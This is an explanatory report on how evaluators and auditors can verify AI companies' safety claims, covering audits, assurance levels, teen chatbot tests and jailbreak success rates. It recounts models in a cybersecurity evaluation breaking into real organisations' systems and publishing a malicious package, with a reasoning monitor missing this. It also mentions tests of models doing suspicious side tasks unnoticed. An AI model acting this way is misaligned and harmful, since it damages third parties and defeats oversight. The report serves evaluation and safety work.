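The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest. An evaluator who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure, as in the earlier 9-to-1 example, needs evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if the safeguard exists as if it doesn't. Suppose every developer with a crisis detector claims to have one, and so do 30% of those without. A claim then raises the probability from 50% to only 77%. For a claim to raise it to 90%, no more than one in nine developers without a detector can make the claim.

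In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch examined AI companies' claims about their safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards kept the risk down. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" against such misuse, but didn't describe the filters or say how well they worked. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the security risks without saying which attackers it could keep out.

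Anthropic and OpenAI had published more about the filters on their models' outputs, and Stein-Perlman thought they gave decent evidence that the filters were hard to bypass. He couldn't tell whether some companies' filters were always on, though. Published details can also expose exceptions. For example, Anthropic's security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Stein-Perlman thought this probably exempted many people, and that an outsider could often get in by hacking one of them. He also noted that Anthropic added the exception just before it had to meet the standard.

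A claim can be true and still describe too little protection. Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's claim to a modest level of security entirely believable, even without supporting evidence, but thought that level too low for the danger. An evaluator who asks only whether a company "protects its model weights" would miss this. Better questions are which attackers the safeguard should stop, whom it exempts and who can switch it off.

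Even good documentation describes how a developer intended a safeguard to work and gives limited insight into how it performs under stress. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members write many of these documents, acknowledges this.

The law can make false statements riskier for AI companies. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines for providers of general-purpose models if they give the European Commission incorrect or misleading information. If a company's website promises safety tests before every release but the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 doesn't mention them, an evaluator should go by the framework.

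These laws offer little help with consumer chatbots. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that various rules cover and found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out social harms such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers these harms only in part. A companion app that exaggerated its crisis detection might break consumer protection law, but probably not SB 53. The EU code may do more for scorecards by opening models to testing. According to Fortune (2026), it calls on developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access.

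Inspection and behavioural tests establish different things, so inspection isn't always the stronger evidence. An inspector who reads the code can confirm that a crisis detector exists even if no test message sets it off, but someone has to send messages to find out whether it recognises a 14-year-old's slang. Likewise, the Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests often catches mistakes that a review of the test methods can't, because they appear only when the tests run.

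### What an outsider can settle

| Safeguard | What an outsider can settle | What needs internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | Whether they work, using a parent's and a child's account | Almost nothing |
| Age check | What it asks for and whether a false answer gets through | How many children get past it |
| Crisis detection | How the chatbot responds to test messages | Whether a separate detector exists, and its error rate |
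| Approval requirement | Whether the agent asks before a test payment or deletion | Whether some routes skip the request |
| Emergency stop | Whether the agent halts partway through a task | Whether hidden processes halt too |
| Sandbox | Whether the agent can reach a file or website that should be off limits | The full configuration, unless the code is public |
| Logs | What the user can see | What the developer records and how long it keeps it |
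| Safety tests before release | Whether the developer publishes results | Whether it ran the tests as described |
| Protection of model weights | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Outsiders can sometimes also confirm that a safeguard is missing. KORA used ordinary accounts and found that eight of 11 apps gave a child who wanted to report abuse no real way to reach an authority that could act.

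Evaluators can move some items out of the right-hand column by rewording them to describe behavior they can test. For example, they could replace "has a crisis detector", which depends on the developer's word, with "responds safely to test messages about suicide". Product A's four unconfirmed safeguards included crisis detection and estimating a user's age from their chats. An evaluator could test these two by posing as a distressed adult and as a 12-year-old. If A passed both tests, it would have seven safeguards present, one absent and two unconfirmed, so it would score at least 70% and beat B under any of the three scoring rules.

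Outsiders can't test log retention or weight security directly. A user who requests their own data may learn that some logs exist, but not whether the developer has deleted others. Nobody should try to steal a company's model to test how well it guards the weights, and a failed attempt would prove little.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor has to check such items from inside the company. The table shows the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose.

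| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its developer interface; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Important systems in more depth; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
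| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the inner workings of every model | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. At AAL-3, the auditor could also rule out any secret training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 would support conclusions that hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat. An agreement between the United States and China might need that level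 of assurance.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can establish whether a company does what its documents describe. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a statement about the security of its model weights would remain unverified. AAL-1 is enough to check whether a written policy exists or whether a filter stops well-known attacks.

Only AAL-1 was feasible when Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to follow by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but called both dates uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but the paper does describe what each level would miss.

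Some auditors have since had deeper access than AAL-1 requires. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how they use these models themselves. But METR's assessment covered a single month, and AAL-2 calls for at least several months of work.

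A scorecard should print the assurance level (AAL) beside the finding and give no points for it, because the level measures the auditor's confidence in the finding. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor.

An accurate audit of one product can also give a misleading picture of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit could find a flagship chatbot well controlled and miss a riskier version built for one customer. A company could also protect its public interface well but leave its model weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

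If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. This is fairer than drawing one from information missing on the company's website, because the company has turned down a specific request.

### Confirming a safeguard without revealing it

Suppose a developer monitors for employees who might steal model weights and doesn't want to publish how. An auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the procedure at the company's offices, interview the staff who run it and check a random sample of past alerts. The scorecard could then print: "The programme was confirmed in March 2026. The auditor read the procedure and checked 20 alerts. The detection methods are withheld." Readers would learn that the safeguard exists and how the auditor confirmed it, but the entry would reveal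 almost nothing that could help a dishonest employee avoid detection.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public. The auditor would state that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about what to leave out. For very sensitive material, they point to software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in use.

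METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an auditor can tell the public a lot about withheld material without disclosing it. Anthropic's report assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act against human interests. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version but let METR read them. For each passage, METR told readers why Anthropic had removed it, whether METR accepted the reason, whether the public lost much, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR considered all five removals reasonable overall, but it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside and suggested a more accurate label for another.

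Readers have to take more on trust when a developer and its outside reviewer settle a point privately. METR had objected that Anthropic needed to look further into why its new model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause in private correspondence and METR dropped the objection, but readers never learn the explanation. METR also wrote that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have published everything it shared privately.

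Private access can also make an auditor more doubtful. Anthropic told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The flaws meant the model was probably worse at this than reported, which was reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

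An auditor's record of disagreement gives readers some reason to believe it when it agrees. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR had seen non-public material and still wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Scorecards could include a short statement like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In it, METR assures readers that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust that METR judged importance well and that the companies showed it a fair sample.

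They also have to trust that the auditor can be honest without losing income. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and point out that other industries often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A company that chooses its own auditor can still reward favourable findings with more work, as the factories in Gujarat could.

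### Whether having a safeguard protects users

Establishing that a safeguard exists is worth much less if products with the safeguard are no safer. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) checked the policies of the 25 chatbots described earlier and also tested how they behaved. One researcher posed as a teenager and held three conversations with each, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

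| | General assistants (10) | Companion chatbots (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a policy on self-harm | 10 (100%) | 7 (47%) |
| Responded appropriately | 25 of 30 conversations (83%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |

The group with more policies behaved much better, so the policies may be a useful sign. But general assistants may also run on better models, and they aren't designed to play a romantic partner. A better test would match each chatbot's policy to its responses, which the paper's main text doesn't do.

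The seven companion chatbots with a self-harm policy gave no referral in at least 16 of their 21 conversations, since all 15 companions together made only five referrals. Only a third of these conversations were about suicide, but the ratings were similar across the three topics. The general assistants all had a policy and still gave no referral in eight of 30 conversations.

A content policy is a weak safeguard, because a company can write one without building anything. The study's figure for age verification has a similar weakness, because Brewster and colleagues counted a chatbot as verifying age even if it only asked for a date of birth. Brewster also cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians, which makes the overall quality of the chatbots' advice hard to judge.

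KORA found a gap between how apps were designed and how they behaved. When it checked the filters, policies and parental controls of 11 apps that children use, the results were middling. But its AI judge gave failing grades to 47% of the 1,144 conversations, and no app earned an A. Ten apps recorded a child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia a helpline number that had stopped working in 2023. A checklist would have recorded that the app refers users to a helpline, and only someone who tried the number would have discovered the problem.

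The best predictor of safety in KORA's tests was whether an app avoided flattering the child. Safeguard checklists rarely include this, since it is more a tendency in the model's behavior than an added feature.

Behavioural tests can also miss problems. KORA's conversations were too short to reveal an attachment that grows over weeks. It also used only four conversations per risk, so an app that fails one in five conversations on a particular risk has a 41% chance of passing all four.

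Common Sense Media currently expects a product to detect at least 95% of clear messages about a crisis, and it often repeats the same prompt because chatbots' answers vary. Confirming a rate that high takes many messages. With 20 messages, a product that detects only 80% has about a 7% chance of reaching 95% by luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, an evaluator would need 59 successes in a row.

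The 95% test covers only "clear" cases, so an app could pass it and still fail a teenager who never mentions suicide directly. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", the scattered signs of a mental health crisis, and that doing well on explicit messages about suicide left most mental health concerns unaddressed.

The type of account tested can also change the result. Common Sense Media uses teenagers' accounts with the protections turned on where it can, which shows how the safeguards work when a family uses them. KORA tests apps in their default mode and sets up a child's profile only if sign-up requires it, which is closer to what happens when a child gives a false age or nobody opens the settings. A scorecard should state which setup it tested, and ideally test both.

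### Testing the model instead of the app

Evaluators often test an AI model through its developer interface, which other companies use to build on the model, because testing is easier to automate there than in the consumer app. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) ran the same tests both ways where possible. It made 420 multi-message attempts, in English and French, to get four companies' products to generate harmful content, and 145 succeeded.

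| Company | Success rate of attacks through the developer interface | Success rate through the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 62% | 38% |
| Google (Gemini) | 62% | 67% |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No public interface | 5% |

Anthropic's Claude resisted nearly every attack through its developer interface, with a success rate of 2%, and its app also refused reliably.

An evaluator who tested only the developer interfaces would have rated ChatGPT and Gemini equally, although ChatGPT's app was much harder to misuse. Steel and colleagues found that the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had tested through the interface, and sometimes a more powerful one. They therefore couldn't tell whether the model or the safeguards OpenAI had added to the app made the difference. Although the result is good evidence about the app that people were using, it does little to show that any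 particular safeguard works.

Meta AI's low rate is easier to explain, because a filter blocked harmful requests before the model could answer. But Meta AI is also the app that gave out the dead helpline number. The filter seems to work well against people who ask for harmful content, but someone in distress needs a helpful reply. Evaluators should therefore name the danger each safeguard addresses and test the safeguard against that danger.

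### A sealed environment with an open door

In July 2026 Anthropic learned that one of its safeguards had not been working. The company tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It runs these tests without some of the usual safeguards, so it relies on keeping the test environment off the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, left the environment online. The models were told that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did.

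The models broke into real organisations' systems. One model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it.

Weaker kinds of evidence would not have exposed the fault. Anthropic could have described the isolation in detail, or sworn to it under penalty of a fine, without lying. An auditor who read the plans and interviewed staff would probably have heard the same account. But anyone who tried to open a web page from inside the environment would have found the fault. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand, and watching the logs in real time, among the steps that could have revealed it sooner.

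Anthropic reported in September that its first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A scorecard item such as "no known security incidents" depends just as much on where someone has looked.

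Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without an internet connection.

Anthropic also tested newer safeguards on records of the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package incident, because it classified the environment as a simulation based on the model's reasoning. A checklist with a single item for "monitors its models" would score both types of monitor the same. These accounts come from the company whose safeguard failed, but METR has agreed to investigate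 independently, with access to staff and a wide range of records.

### Replies, dates and expiry

Evaluators also make mistakes, so developers need a chance to correct them. Common Sense Media shares its findings with a company before publishing them. It considers feedback on the facts but doesn't let the company edit or approve the assessment. Brundage and colleagues would also include a company's objections and the auditor's response in the final record where appropriate, so that readers can judge both. They would limit replies to set points in the process, because a company that can object at any time can wear an auditor down.

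Developers often answer a bad result by saying the product has since changed. After Common Sense Media criticised chatbots' handling of mental health, Meta replied that the test took place before the company "introduced important updates to make AI safer for teens", according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. That may well be true, but the improvement is unverified until someone repeats the test. The evaluator should print the reply beside the dated result, as Australia's regulator did, and say when a new test will take place. Without a new test, a failure could stay on a company's record for years after the company fixed the problem.

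Good results go out of date too. If changes that affect a safeguard happen at random, on average once every three months, a finding has about a 72% chance of still describing the product after one month and a 14% chance after six. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the audit schedule to how fast things change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year and after a new release or serious incident, and use automated checks for the parts that change constantly. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse if any of them changed.

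Evaluators won't notice every change, so each finding also needs an expiry date. A finding about a chatbot's crisis responses might expire after three months, and one about the security around a model's weights after a year.

When a finding expires, the item should become unconfirmed again, with a note such as "last confirmed in March 2026". Under the count-as-absent rule, the developer would then lose a point even if the evaluator had just been slow to repeat the test. It would be fairer to make evaluators responsible for renewing anything they can test from outside, and to let the developer keep the point until they do so. Developers would be responsible for renewing evidence that only they can supply.

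### What a small developer can afford

By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, AAL-1 audits of 11 apps would cost between $3.3 million and $6.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. They are also for frontier AI companies, so an audit of a simple companion app should cost less, but few start-ups could pay for one.

Behavioural tests are much cheaper. KORA's benchmark is free and open source, and KORA says adding it to an app should take less than an hour, although running it uses paid AI models. A start-up could run the test itself and send in the results, and the evaluator could repeat a random sample of the conversations.

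Developers can adjust their products to a test they can see. Common Sense Media warns that a company can improve its result on a benchmark without removing the underlying harm. To limit this, evaluators can keep some scenarios private, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at auditors' test material or train on it without permission.

For hidden safeguards, an evaluator could ask for a video call in which an engineer opens the log settings and runs the crisis detector on messages the evaluator chooses. A developer could stage such a call, but that would take far more effort than writing a false sentence on a website. The call would take an hour of an engineer's time, which is reasonable to ask of a company with five employees.

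Small developers don't need to prove everything that large ones do. A start-up that builds its chatbot on another company's model usually has no model weights to protect, so the item on securing weights doesn't apply. If the model's developer has passed an audit of its safety testing, the start-up could cite that result for the item on safety testing. It would still need to test its own app, because its instructions, filters and choice of model can change how the chatbot responds to users.
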